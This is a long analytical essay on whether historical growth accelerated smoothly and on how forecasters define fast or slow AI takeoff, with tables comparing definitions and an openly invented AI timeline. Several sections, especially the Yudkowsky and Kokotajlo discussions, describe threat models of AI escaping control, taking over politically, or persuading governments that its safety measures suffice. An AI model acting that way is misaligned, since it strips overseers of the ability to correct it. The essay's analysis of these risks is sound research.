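He fitted the growth law to the standard population estimates, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding later dates one at a time. The estimate of b was not clearly above 0 until about 1750. With figures up to 1700, the plausible range was roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes 0, or plain exponential growth. When he gave longer intervals more weight, b was clearly positive for most of the period. But this result depended on a single interval, 10,000 to 5000 BCE, which covers the first move into farming. Without it, b was again indistinguishable from 0 until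 about the Industrial Revolution.

Fitting the law to the whole of history can't show whether growth accelerated continuously or in separate breaks. If population had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown by 2 per cent a year, the same calculation would give a b clearly above 0, which implies a general tendency to accelerate, even though the growth rate had jumped only once. Kremer's close fit over the full period is therefore weaker support for his theory than it looks.

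Garfinkel also thought most of the early population figures were close to worthless. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He looked for better evidence in regional studies that estimate population from radiocarbon dates. Most of their graphs showed a large burst of growth, often around the start of intensive farming, followed by a flat or falling population.

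He concluded that nobody knows much about growth before industry, but he leaned towards the view that the way growth worked changed around 1800, as did most economic historians he had read. China had about thirty times Britain's population and was similarly advanced, yet it made little technical progress while Britain industrialized. That is hard to explain with a theory in which more people produce more ideas. South Korea's economy has at times grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's, so something other than size can hold growth back.

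He also thought the sources of growth had changed. Between about 200 and 1800 CE, China's growth came largely from new crops, newly cleared land and better markets, and only a little from machines. Nearly all its energy came from plants, the limit that Wrigley described for Britain. The estimate that English productivity did not grow before 1600 also fits this view, although England was a small part of the world.

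### Replies to Garfinkel

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying below Garfinkel's review, agreed that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE were too poor to use. But he pointed out that their slow growth was also one of the main pieces of evidence against steady acceleration, so discarding them weakens both sides. He thought this should favor steady acceleration, the simpler theory. A model with three phases needs more adjustable numbers, and in his view people take it seriously mainly because they already believe in two revolutions. The figures since 1500 are better, and they show growth speeding up over several centuries.

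Christiano also questioned the list of things that changed with industry, such as energy, education, law and attitudes to progress. He argued that if all of them mattered and changed at different times, growth should have risen gradually. Garfinkel answered that they changed within the same few centuries and were probably connected. He cited Robert Allen's account, in which trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and those inventions led to further ones.

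Roodman's main objection was that Garfinkel had often tested the wrong claim. Kremer's theory requires b to be 1, but growth accelerates without limit for any b above 0. A range of −0.2 to 0.5 excludes Kremer's value and, narrowly, Roodman's 0.55, but it allows a b of 0.3 or 0.4. Roodman added that a claim about fit means little unless it specifies how large and how random the errors should be, because any curve fits if the errors can be anything. Garfinkel accepted both criticisms. Roodman accepted that growth may have come in bursts, and called the regional radiocarbon evidence his favourite part of the review.

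Another participant objected that historians have written many books on why industry began in north-western Europe and not in China, and that there would be little to explain if industrialization followed automatically from a long trend. Christiano replied that random variation in a model like Roodman's amounts to about 500 years, so a Chinese industrial revolution a few centuries after Europe's would fit the model. He noted that China's population more than doubled between 1700 and 1800. Garfinkel attributed the increase mainly to potatoes, maize and other American crops that grew on poor land. He cited estimates that industry's share of the Chinese economy fell by half between 1600 and 1840 and that income per person fell by about a quarter.

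Christiano accepted that this growth might have been a blip, but still expected China to have industrialized within 500 or 1,000 years. His defence keeps the theory consistent with the facts but makes it useless for dating the Industrial Revolution, because it allows chance to delay industrialization by several times the 70 years from 1760 to 1830.

The economic historian Anton Howes described how both views could be partly right, with a long acceleration made up of many short bursts. Each improvement, such as replacing ploughs with tractors, brings large gains at first and smaller ones later, until every farm that can use it has adopted it. Growth looks smooth when new improvements arrive before the gains from old ones run out, and stagnant when they don't.

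### Why the ancient figures can't decide it

Growth within the farming era would be the best test. World output in Roodman's series rose about 200-fold between 5000 BCE and 1700 CE. If b was 0.55 throughout, the growth rate should have risen about eighteenfold. If farming was a single phase, as Hanson thought, the rate should have varied around a constant level.

This test depends on a few population estimates. In the figures that DeLong (1998) took from Kremer, world population was 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. It doubled about every 1,850 years before the year 1 and about every 1,130 years after that, which looks like acceleration. But if the true figure for the year 1 was 231 million, growth was equally fast in both periods, and if it was 255 million, growth slowed down. One database that Roodman used gives an uncertainty of 75 per cent either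 way for the year 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BCE. Estimates for the Roman Empire alone differ by a factor of three, according to *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, a 2015 post on the history blog Book and Sword.

Different series often agree, but they share sources. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, traces Kremer's figures mainly to Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), and finds that the economist Angus Maddison also relied heavily on the atlas for dates before 1500. Roodman uses the atlas too. McEvedy and Jones wrote that they hadn't "pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Book and Sword objects that they tended to assume exponential growth and chose numbers to match. If so, their figures can't be evidence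 for the shape of the curve.

Output figures add little independent information, because economists calculated most of the early ones from population. Roodman set income at $400 a head in 10,000 BCE and filled the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. In his series, world income per head therefore falls between 1300 and 1400, even though the Black Death raised wages in England during that century. DeLong estimated income from population growth, using a relationship he found in data from the nineteenth century onwards. He estimated that income per head rose from $404 to $494 during the first millennium, whereas Maddison estimated that it fell from $467 to $453.

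Comparing separate continents would also help, since growth in the Americas before 1492 was independent of growth in Eurasia. Roodman considered this but decided against it because the atlas has only seven population estimates for the Americas between 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE. *Book and Sword* notes that estimates of the population there in 1492 differ by a factor of twenty. This uncertainty also weakens Kremer's comparison of isolated societies.

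Radiocarbon dates are the most promising alternative because they don't depend on the atlas. Garfinkel took the regional bursts as a sign of phases. Christiano argued that random variation around a steady acceleration would produce similar bursts, and that the bursts came at different times in different places. He also doubted that the method can track population when people are changing how they live, because settled farmers may leave behind more charcoal and bones than the same number of foragers. Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon evidence is useless for this question.

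## What people mean by a fast or a slow AI takeoff

Forecasters have chosen very different start and end markers for an AI takeoff, so two people who expect the same events can disagree about whether it will be fast.

### From human level to superintelligence

Early disputes about takeoff were as much about whether one AI project would get far ahead of the rest as about how long takeoff would last. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of the terms in use, traces "hard takeoff", or "foom", to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He expected a single AI to improve, most likely by improving itself, until the rest of the world could no longer control it. Robin Hanson, an economist who studied growth modes, objected that no one project would get so far ahead of the others. People called his view "slow", although he thought that AI could make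 world output double within months.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff speed by the clock time between a system reaching roughly human level and its intelligence vastly exceeding that of all humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Over decades, governments could respond and researchers could test slightly stronger systems one at a time, but a few days would be too short for either, and the outcome would depend heavily on whichever project got there first.

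Both of Bostrom's markers are hard to observe. Baumann, in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, objects to the first because AI's abilities are so uneven. By the time an AI at least matches people at every intellectual task, it will far surpass them at most of those tasks, so human level would come at the end of the transition. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* goes further, arguing that no capability threshold has any special significance, so nobody could observe AGI arriving. The essay notes that several prominent commentators had already called o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, a kind of AGI. On their view, the takeoff as Bostrom defines it would have begun that year.

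The choice of start marker also biases estimates of takeoff speed. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean a milder version of it. Their start marker comes sooner, so the time from there to superintelligence looks longer, though they may expect the same events as everyone else.

The forecasters behind AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly gave up on AGI as a marker and defined a chain of narrower ones:

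- An Automated Coder can do all the coding at a leading AI company. If someone dropped it into the company today with 5 per cent of the computing power, it would be as productive as all the human coders working without AI.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher can also match the best human researcher at choosing experiments and learning from them, which the group calls research taste. The company no longer needs human researchers.
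- A superintelligence is ahead of the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice as much as the best people are ahead of the median professional.

Two other milestones come between the last two, and one of them, an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is close to what others call AGI. This sequence starts earlier than Bostrom's measure, which begins at human level, because an Automated Coder only needs to be good at coding. A takeoff that lasts two years when measured from the first Automated Coder might therefore last only a few months when measured from human level.

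In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, published odds for the time from the first milestone to the last. With his settings, the group's model gave a 26 per cent chance of less than one year and a 43 per cent chance of less than three. His own estimates were higher, at 30 and 60 per cent, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip manufacture and the wider economy, and because he thought companies might move to research that needs less computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, shifted his estimates the same way, but he trusted the model less on takeoff than on when the first milestones would arrive.

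The speed of a takeoff depends largely on whether each doubling of the AI research speed-up takes less time than the one before. The same test distinguishes accelerating growth from steady growth in the long historical record. In the median case of AI Futures Project's model, each doubling would take 20 per cent longer than the last if better research taste were the only source of progress. Doublings got shorter in 38 per cent of the simulations. Takeoff can still be quick in the median case because the company keeps adding computing power. AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses, so its odds are more like organized judgement than measurement.

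### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

Tom Davidson thought the more important period came before AGI, while AI was weaker than people but already very useful. His 2023 report for Open Philanthropy measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100 per cent. "Readily" means that firms would profit from rearranging their work around the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as the work requires.

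Davidson called the 20 per cent starting point fairly arbitrary. At 5 per cent, one success such as self-driving cars could mark the start of takeoff, and by 50 per cent AI might already be transforming the world. World output was about $100 trillion a year and workers received about half of it, so AI that could do 20 per cent of their work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. Takeoff ends when AI could replace all human cognitive work. Davidson believed that by then AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently if that were its goal.

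He estimated the duration by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train the second AI than the first. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, or four orders of magnitude. If companies raise effective compute by half an order of magnitude (about threefold) each year, they cover the distance in eight years. A more careful simulation of human investment raised this to about twelve years, and letting AI speed up research and the economy cut it to about five. He then ran the simulation many times with uncertain inputs and got a median of about three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5.

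That median dates from January 2023, when the same model put AGI at 2043. AI Futures Project noted in December 2025 that computing power and algorithms had both improved faster than Davidson expected. With newer inputs, his model gave a median AGI date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Davidson also expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI. His forecast is a moderate takeoff of some months by Bostrom's definition, but a three-year takeoff by his own. He acknowledged that his definition is also hard to apply, because it's hard to measure what share of tasks AI can do, and the list of tasks changes as the economy creates new ones. He considered instead timing the rise in economic growth from 5 to 30 per cent a year, which would be easy to observe, but he objected that bottlenecks could hold output back for a long time while AI's abilities exploded.

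### Two doublings of world output

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, defines takeoff speed by the growth of world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. At 3 per cent growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years needs growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year needs 100 per cent. The definition therefore depends on whether the world has several years of extraordinary growth before growth becomes even faster.

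Christiano expected that it would, because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best one. He thought someone would build a very powerful AI before anyone built an incredibly powerful one, and that the earlier AI would already have changed the economy and the balance of military power. A slow takeoff in his sense means AI has large effects sooner, relative to the arrival of superintelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave about a one in three chance to a fast takeoff.

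Christiano meant the four-to-one ratio to be steeper than anything in history. AI Impacts, a research group, then found two exceptions in one series of world output, both around the beginnings of farming. Christiano accepted that he was wrong, although he doubted the ancient figures.

The accelerating growth law that Roodman fitted to world output would normally give a slow takeoff. A four-year doubling is followed immediately by a one-year doubling only if b, which measures how strongly growth accelerates, is 2, well above Roodman's 0.55 or Kremer's 1. At Kremer's value, the four-year doubling is followed by doublings of two years, one year and six months. This passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, but output would reach infinity only four years after the four-year doubling ended.

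*A slow takeoff might still look fast* also points out that AI can improve steadily and still produce a fast takeoff. In a reply to that post, Christiano worked through the simplest case, in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and world output is the sum of human and AI output. The table below keeps human output at 100 and multiplies AI output by the same number each year. Year 0 is the start of the first one-year doubling of world output.

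| Year | AI output, tripling | World output | AI output, quadrupling | World output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 101 | 0.2 | 100 |
| −3 | 4 | 104 | 0.8 | 101 |
| −2 | 11 | 111 | 3 | 103 |
| −1 | 33 | 133 | 12.5 | 112.5 |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 1 | 300 | 400 | 200 | 300 |

If AI output triples each year, world output almost doubles in the four years before year 0, when it starts to double annually. A little growth in human output would complete the earlier doubling, so the takeoff is barely slow. If AI output quadruples each year, world output rises by only half over those four years, so the takeoff is fast. AI output grows smoothly in both cases. In the second, AI adds only about 3 per cent to the economy two years before year 0.

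Christiano judged that the output of general AI systems was already more than tripling each year, and he raised his probability of a fast takeoff to 40–50 per cent, though nearly all the fast takeoffs he had in mind were close to the boundary with slow ones. He expected people and AI together to produce more than the sum of their separate outputs, which would make the takeoff slower, but another commenter thought this effect too small to matter. Christiano also thought the verdict might depend on how statisticians value AI research relative to other mental work, so the same events could count as either a fast or a slow takeoff.

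Economists have also broadened the output definition. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses "takeoff" for explosive growth driven by AI, in which production relies mostly on capital, including AI, and less and less on labour. It follows twelve indicators, so a flaw in any one matters less.

### Whether control could be lost before output moves

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a transcript in which Yudkowsky goes through Christiano's essay line by line and the two then argue. Yudkowsky expects a fast takeoff by Christiano's rule, if an AI consuming the solar system within days counts as a doubling of output. But he objects to Christiano's description of fast takeoff as growth leaping from 3 to 3,000 per cent a year, because he expects growth to stay at about 5 per cent until an AI kills everyone.

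The first part of his argument is that a technology may have nearly all the ingredients of a later one but almost none of its effect. By his reckoning, chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's design, but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. He also knew of no cryptocurrency that used most of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and carried a tenth of its transactions. Thresholds can produce such gaps even when the underlying change is continuous. For example, a nuclear chain reaction dies away if each fission causes 0.999 more on average, but grows without limit if each causes 1.001.

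Second, rules and institutions hold output back more than a shortage of ideas does. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining time is spent getting permission to sell it. An AI that made inventing things easier would run into the same obstacles in housing, medicine and transport. World output would therefore stay on its usual path until some AI was powerful enough to ignore the rules, and by then measuring output would no longer help anyone.

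Later in his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that AI should overtake people as the main source of AI progress when it is about as fast as they are, and he saw no reason for it to be thousands of times faster by then. He expected that AI, at the point where it matches people, would take about a year to become twice as useful, not weeks. If AI then doubled the speed of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three.

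He also thought Yudkowsky's favourite examples came from neglected fields. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, improved abruptly on its predecessors because a large laboratory had moved into a field of individual programmers. By the time AI could transform the economy, he expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars, leaving few easy gains for any one company to find. He doubted that every country would forbid AI from helping to make factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He accepted that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research and then one day changed their minds.

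Christiano's account makes more predictions about the period before the decisive point, so it can be tested sooner. He complained that Yudkowsky's forecast was compatible with almost anything happening until the end. This is a fair criticism of the forecast as a guide to the years before takeoff, but it doesn't make the forecast false. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure AI progress well enough to compare it with human speed. Christiano suggested tracking how much less computing power the same task needs each year.

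Kokotajlo has a different objection to measuring takeoff by output, and it doesn't depend on any sudden leap. He argues that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Some set of AI abilities would cause that loss after a delay, and another set would speed up the economy after a delay. The two sets need not arrive together or have equally long delays.

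He gave several ways the point of no return could come before the economy accelerates. Accelerating the whole economy means designing products, testing them, building factories and competing with established firms, which could take years, while a political or military takeover might take less time. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be the power behind a political faction, but firms won't replace most workers with AI until it is cheaper than the workers are. An AI might bring about the point of no return just by persuading governments that its safety measures work and that the people who want more of them are paranoid. Rival powers might also keep their best systems off the market, so that output grows slowly while the systems improve quickly.

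Kokotajlo used European conquest as a historical example of a point of no return that, for many peoples, came well before world economic growth sped up. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output picked up strongly only around 1850. One reader replied that growth in Britain was already unusual by 1700. Its population grew by about 0.14 per cent a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39 per cent a year from 1500 to 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that the example supported him less than he had thought. National figures would have given an earlier warning than world figures.

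Christiano also replied that output should accelerate first, because companies can develop and deploy AI products much faster than earlier technologies. These products might transform much of the economy in the months or years before a far better system arrived. This answers Kokotajlo's point about delays only if governments and firms adopt the products that quickly, and Yudkowsky's point about regulation applies to that adoption.

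Kokotajlo makes a strong case against using economic output as a warning, since it might change only after control has been lost. Output is still useful as a record of how far the economy has changed. He would call a takeoff slow to the extent that the period before the point of no return has small failures to learn from, varied AI systems, widespread alarm, many competing projects and obvious upheaval. He conceded that there is no precise test for this list. Christiano's rule is much easier to apply, but its result may come too late to act on.

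### AI's share of activity and the pace of invention

Baumann proposes using the share of world economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems instead of the human-level marker. A takeoff is soft if the share rises slowly and hard if it rises quickly. The share can rise from a few per cent to a majority without any single AI matching people at everything, so uneven abilities are less of a problem for this measure. It could also show AI's early growth in the quadrupling example above, where total output hardly changes.

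*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* notes that Baumann allows takeoff speed to be measured in economic time, which adjusts for the rate of growth, or political time, which adjusts for the rate of social change, as well as in clock time. In economic time, three years in which output doubles annually are as long as about 70 years at today's 23-year doubling time. Hanson used the same idea when he compared the farming transition with the doubling time of the foraging economy. The adjustment makes sense for comparing eras, but a parliament could still have only three years to pass a law during a takeoff that lasts about 70 years in economic time.

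Cotra thinks "AGI" and "superintelligence" are slippery terms, and that it's hard to say how intelligent a system is without naming what it could achieve. Her measure is progress in physical technology, including batteries, materials, robotics, industrial chemistry and spacecraft. She takes the average pace of the past 20 years or so as normal, and supposes that in 2028 AI takes over all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields. She then asks how many years of progress at the normal pace the fields would make in each calendar year. If they made ten, they would reach the technology otherwise expected in 2100 about seven years after 2028. If they made a hundred, they would reach it in less than nine months.

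People with a fast-takeoff view expect self-improving AI to become vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. They expect centuries of progress to follow in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI has to automate factories and chip-making before it can improve itself so quickly, so people see physical changes before AI can do all of scientists' work. The world still becomes unrecognizable within a few years. Cotra suspects that most people who aren't worried about AI expect no takeoff, because they think AI will make research modestly faster or merely stop it from slowing down.

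She argues that this one number underlies many policy disputes. A country with a six-month lead in AI could probably impose its will on the others if that lead turned into centuries in weapons, but probably not if it were worth only a few ordinary years of research. Her measure is also closer to real-world power than the share of tasks that AI can do. But there is no agreed unit for a year of progress in batteries, let alone for batteries and spacecraft together. Any average needs weights, and poor weights made Hoffmann's index of British industry grow far too fast.

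### Three meanings of "slow"

In these definitions, "slow" has three different meanings. Bostrom used it to mean long in calendar time. It can also mean smooth, without any sudden jump. Christiano used it to mean that AI becomes visible in the economy before the decisive point.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives a way to measure how smooth progress is. A discontinuity is an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend, and its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If a score had been rising by 10 points a year and one new system added 50 points at once, the discontinuity would be five years. The size depends on which past period the forecaster extrapolates from. Someone who extrapolated from the eighteenth century would have badly underestimated technological progress in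 the nineteenth, even though no single invention caused the difference.

A smooth takeoff can be very short. In Davidson's model, effective compute rises continuously, speeding up as AI helps with the work, and the median takeoff lasts three years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compared this with the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, treats speed and continuity as separate dimensions. A takeoff can also be smooth and short without becoming visible in total output, as when AI output quadruples every year.

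Christiano once described his slow takeoff as the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. If the revolution lasted 70 years, that is between about eight months and seven years, which few people outside this debate would call slow. Alexander noted that a "slow" takeoff is in one sense faster, since AI helps with research earlier and so is more capable at every date. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's version of this claim was misleading because it lines up the two scenarios at the date of superintelligence, which itself depends on which scenario is right. He said people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from today.

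| Definition | Start marker | End marker | Yardstick | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, foom | One AI begins to improve rapidly | The world can no longer control it | One system's lead over everyone else | Whether a single project could decide the outcome |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Roughly human-level AI | AI far beyond humanity's combined intelligence | Clock time | Time for institutions to respond and researchers to test |
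| Christiano, 2018 | A four-year doubling of world output | The first one-year doubling | Which comes first | Whether weaker AI transforms the world before the strongest arrives |
| Baumann | AI has a chosen small share of economic activity | AI has a chosen large share | Speed at which the share rises | Avoids the human-level threshold |
| Kokotajlo | The period before the point of no return | People lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk | Warnings, alarm, variety, competition and upheaval | Control could be lost before output moves |
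| Davidson, 2023 | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% | Clock time | Covers the period before AGI, when AI is already very useful |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Clock time | Follows the automation of AI research step by step |
| Cotra, 2026 | AI does all the intellectual work in physical technology | None, since it measures a rate | Years of past progress per calendar year | Ties AI's power to what it can achieve in the world |

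## How the choice of dates and yardstick changes the verdict

This history of AI is invented for illustration. Deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that today's AI relies on, succeeds in 2012, and mass use of AI begins in 2022. AI takes over AI research in 2028, and superintelligence arrives in 2029. AI does half of all cognitive work by 2035, and by 2040 world output has doubled within a single year for the first time.

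Any two of these six dates can serve as the start and end markers of a takeoff. That makes fifteen possible durations, from 1 year to 28, with a middle value of 11. These are seven of them:

| Start marker | End marker | Duration | What it times |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research automated, 2028 | Superintelligence, 2029 | 1 year | Progress inside laboratories |
| Mass use, 2022 | Superintelligence, 2029 | 7 years | How long the public has to notice |
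| AI research automated, 2028 | Half of cognitive work, 2035 | 7 years | Spread from laboratories to workplaces |
| Mass use, 2022 | Half of cognitive work, 2035 | 13 years | Change in most people's jobs |
| Deep learning, 2012 | Superintelligence, 2029 | 17 years | The technical path |
| Deep learning, 2012 | Half of cognitive work, 2035 | 23 years | First appearance to general adoption |
| Deep learning, 2012 | First one-year doubling of output, 2040 | 28 years | Invention to its effect on output |

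The same events count as a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale if they are measured as taking one year, and as a slow one if they are measured as taking 28. The choice also changes how AI compares with steam, which took 80 to 100 years to go from Watt's patent to its largest effect on productivity. AI looks almost a hundred times as fast as steam if the 1-year figure is used. It is about three times as fast using the 28-year figure, which, like the steam figure, runs from invention to economic effect.

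### Five rules applied to three transitions

Historians and forecasters have at least five ways to time a change. They can count the years from first appearance to dominance, count only the years of fastest change, or measure how long the new way of doing things took to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the total. They can apply Christiano's doubling rule, under which a takeoff is slow if output doubles over some four-year period before the first one-year doubling begins. Or they can ask how long people could still have changed the outcome, which is Kokotajlo's concern in writing about a point of no return.

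Under the first rule, *Rice Domestication Revealed by Reduced Shattering of Archaeological rice* gives at least 2,000 or 3,000 years for southwest Asian wheat and barley, and *On the Origins and Dissemination of Domesticated Sorghum and Pearl Millet* gives 3,000 or 4,000. An earlier start marker would add a great deal, since selection on these cereals probably began more than ten thousand years before domesticated forms appeared, according to *A re‐evaluation of the domestication bottleneck from archaeogenomic evidence*.

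| Rule | Neolithic Revolution | Industrial Revolution | AI, in the invented history |
|---|---|---|---|
| First appearance to dominance | 2,000 to 4,000 years (southwest Asian cereals) | 80 to 100 years (steam) | 23 years (deep learning to half of cognitive work) |
| Years of fastest change | 1,000 years (strongest selection on cereals) | about 20 years (steam's peak, 1850–1870) | 1 year (2028–2029) |
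| 10% to 90% share | 2,400 years (Hanson's growth modes) | 430 years (Hanson's growth modes) or 280 (coal's share of energy) | 14 years, if AI does a tenth of cognitive work in 2028 |
| Four-to-one doubling | Fast | Slow | Either, depending on output before 2039 |
| Time in which people could change the outcome | up to 3,900 years (eastern North America) | up to 700 years, ending by 1700 (peoples whom Europeans came to dominate) | 7 years (2022–2029), if people lose control when superintelligence arrives |

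By four of the rules, each transition is much shorter than the one before. The doubling rule reverses the order of the first two, making the farming transition shorter than the industrial one. The yardsticks also differ within rows. The years of fastest change, for example, refer to crop genes for farming, productivity for industry and abilities for AI. Timing all three by output would give different numbers.

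### How long an S-shaped spread takes

New techniques often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, fastest at the halfway point, and slowly again as the last users adopt them. In the simplest version, if s is the share that has changed over and k is the rate of spread,

ds/dt = k × s × (1 − s)

The odds, s ÷ (1 − s), then grow exponentially at rate k. When the share is 10 per cent the odds are 1 to 9, and when it is 90 per cent they are 9 to 1, so the odds have to rise 81-fold in between. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, which gives

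time from 10% to 90% = 4.39 ÷ k

If k is 0.1 a year, the change takes about 44 years.

The two figures from Hanson in the table come from his model, in which the odds of a new growth mode rise at a rate, k, equal to his blending number, c, multiplied by the gap between the growth rates of the new mode and the old one. Industry grows by 11 per cent a year and farming by about 0.08 per cent, and c is 0.094, so k is about 0.01 and the change takes 430 years. If the two modes simply added together (c = 1), the same growth rates would give 40 years, so most of the length of Hanson's industrial transition comes from the fitted value of c.

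Coal gives a second estimate. It supplied about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560 and half by 1700. If its share grew along a symmetrical curve, the rise from 50 to 90 per cent would also have taken 140 years, so coal would have reached 90 per cent in about 1840, 280 years after 1560.

The measured duration of a transition depends as much on the chosen thresholds as on the rate of change. On a logistic curve with rate k, going from 40 to 60 per cent takes 0.81 ÷ k, and going from 1 to 99 per cent takes 9.19 ÷ k, eleven times as long. Under the strongest selection that Allaby and colleagues found in barley, the non-shattering share would need about 880 harvests to go from 10 to 90 per cent, but about 3,700 to go from one plant in a million to 99 in 100. Two archaeologists who agreed on the whole process could therefore report durations that differ by a factor of four.

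The invented history fixes only one point on the curve for cognitive work, the halfway mark in 2035. If AI does a tenth of that work in 2028, the rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes 14 years. If it doesn't reach a tenth until 2032, the same rise takes 6 years.

A stricter standard for what AI can do delays every milestone by a similar amount. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Its main graph uses a 50 per cent success rate. According to *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), raising the rate to 80 per cent greatly shortens the tasks, to 26 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, but leaves their doubling time about the same. Suppose the stricter standard cuts task length to a quarter. Every milestone then arrives two doubling times later, and the interval between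 any two milestones is unchanged. The measured takeoff lengthens only if a forecaster uses the loose standard for its start and the strict one for its end, which is easy to do by accident because people notice first successes and then wait for reliable ones.

### The doubling rule and smooth acceleration

Kremer and Roodman fitted the growth law dY/dt = aY^(1+b) to history, where Y is output and b is how strongly growth speeds up as output rises. Under this law, each doubling of output takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before.

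If the first one-year doubling of output follows this law, the doubling before it took 2^b years. The takeoff is slow if that was four years or less, which is true whenever b is 2 or less:

| b | Length of the doubling before a one-year doubling | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (Roodman's estimate) | 1.5 years | Slow |
| 1 (Kremer's prediction) | 2 years | Slow |
| 2 | 4 years | Just slow |
| 3 | 8 years | Fast |

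The pace, a, drops out of the calculation. Christiano wrote that his rule should hold on other timescales too, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Under that general rule, smooth acceleration with a b of 1 counts as slow whether it lasts eight thousand years or eight. So the rule shows where growth sped up more abruptly than a b of 2 would allow, but not whether the change was quick.

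A small new sector growing inside a stagnant economy produces this pattern. If the old economy stays at 100 and a new one starts at 1 and doubles every 900 years, the total takes about 6,000 years to double and then about 1,400 years to double again. The first doubling takes a little over four times as long as the second, so this counts as a fast takeoff even though it lasts more than seven millennia. The ratio and the verdict would be the same if the new sector doubled every nine months.

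The verdict also depends on whether someone uses the general rule or only the one-year version. If AI output triples every year while the human economy grows by 1 per cent a year, the takeoff is barely slow by the one-year version. It is fast by the general rule because, when AI produces half as much as people do, total output will double in the next 1.3 years but has not doubled in the previous five.

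The date of a break depends partly on what kind of growth a researcher regards as steady. *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2023) found that across countries and periods, productivity rises by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. This corresponds to b = −1, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. For the distant past, Philippon's model is a series of straight lines that get steeper around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Bouscasse and colleagues look for changes in the percentage rate and put the first break in England around 1600.

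### Checking the rule against world output

In AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), Kokotajlo checked the doubling rule against a historical series of world output. For each date, he calculated how long output had taken to double and whether an earlier doubling had taken no more than four times as long.

Only two periods broke the rule. Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BCE, but had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BCE, apparently without having doubled before in 24,000 years or less. At the pace of the 15,000 years before 10,000 BCE, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. AI Impacts was less sure of this second case because there are few estimates for earlier dates.

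The centuries after 1300 came close to breaking the rule. Output doubled within 300 years, but it had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300 because it fell between 1100 and 1300. The rule still holds because output did double in the 1,200 years that ended in 1200.

Industrialization counts as slow by a comfortable margin. Most of the series comes from De Long (1998), *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* If we interpolate between the dates in its table, output took about 134 years to double before 1800 and about 47 years afterwards, a ratio of just under three to one. This ratio exaggerates the change, because De Long multiplied growth after 1800 by an extra factor of four to allow for new kinds of goods, a choice the paper calls "somewhat arbitrary". Without that adjustment, the second doubling takes about 76 years and the ratio falls below two.

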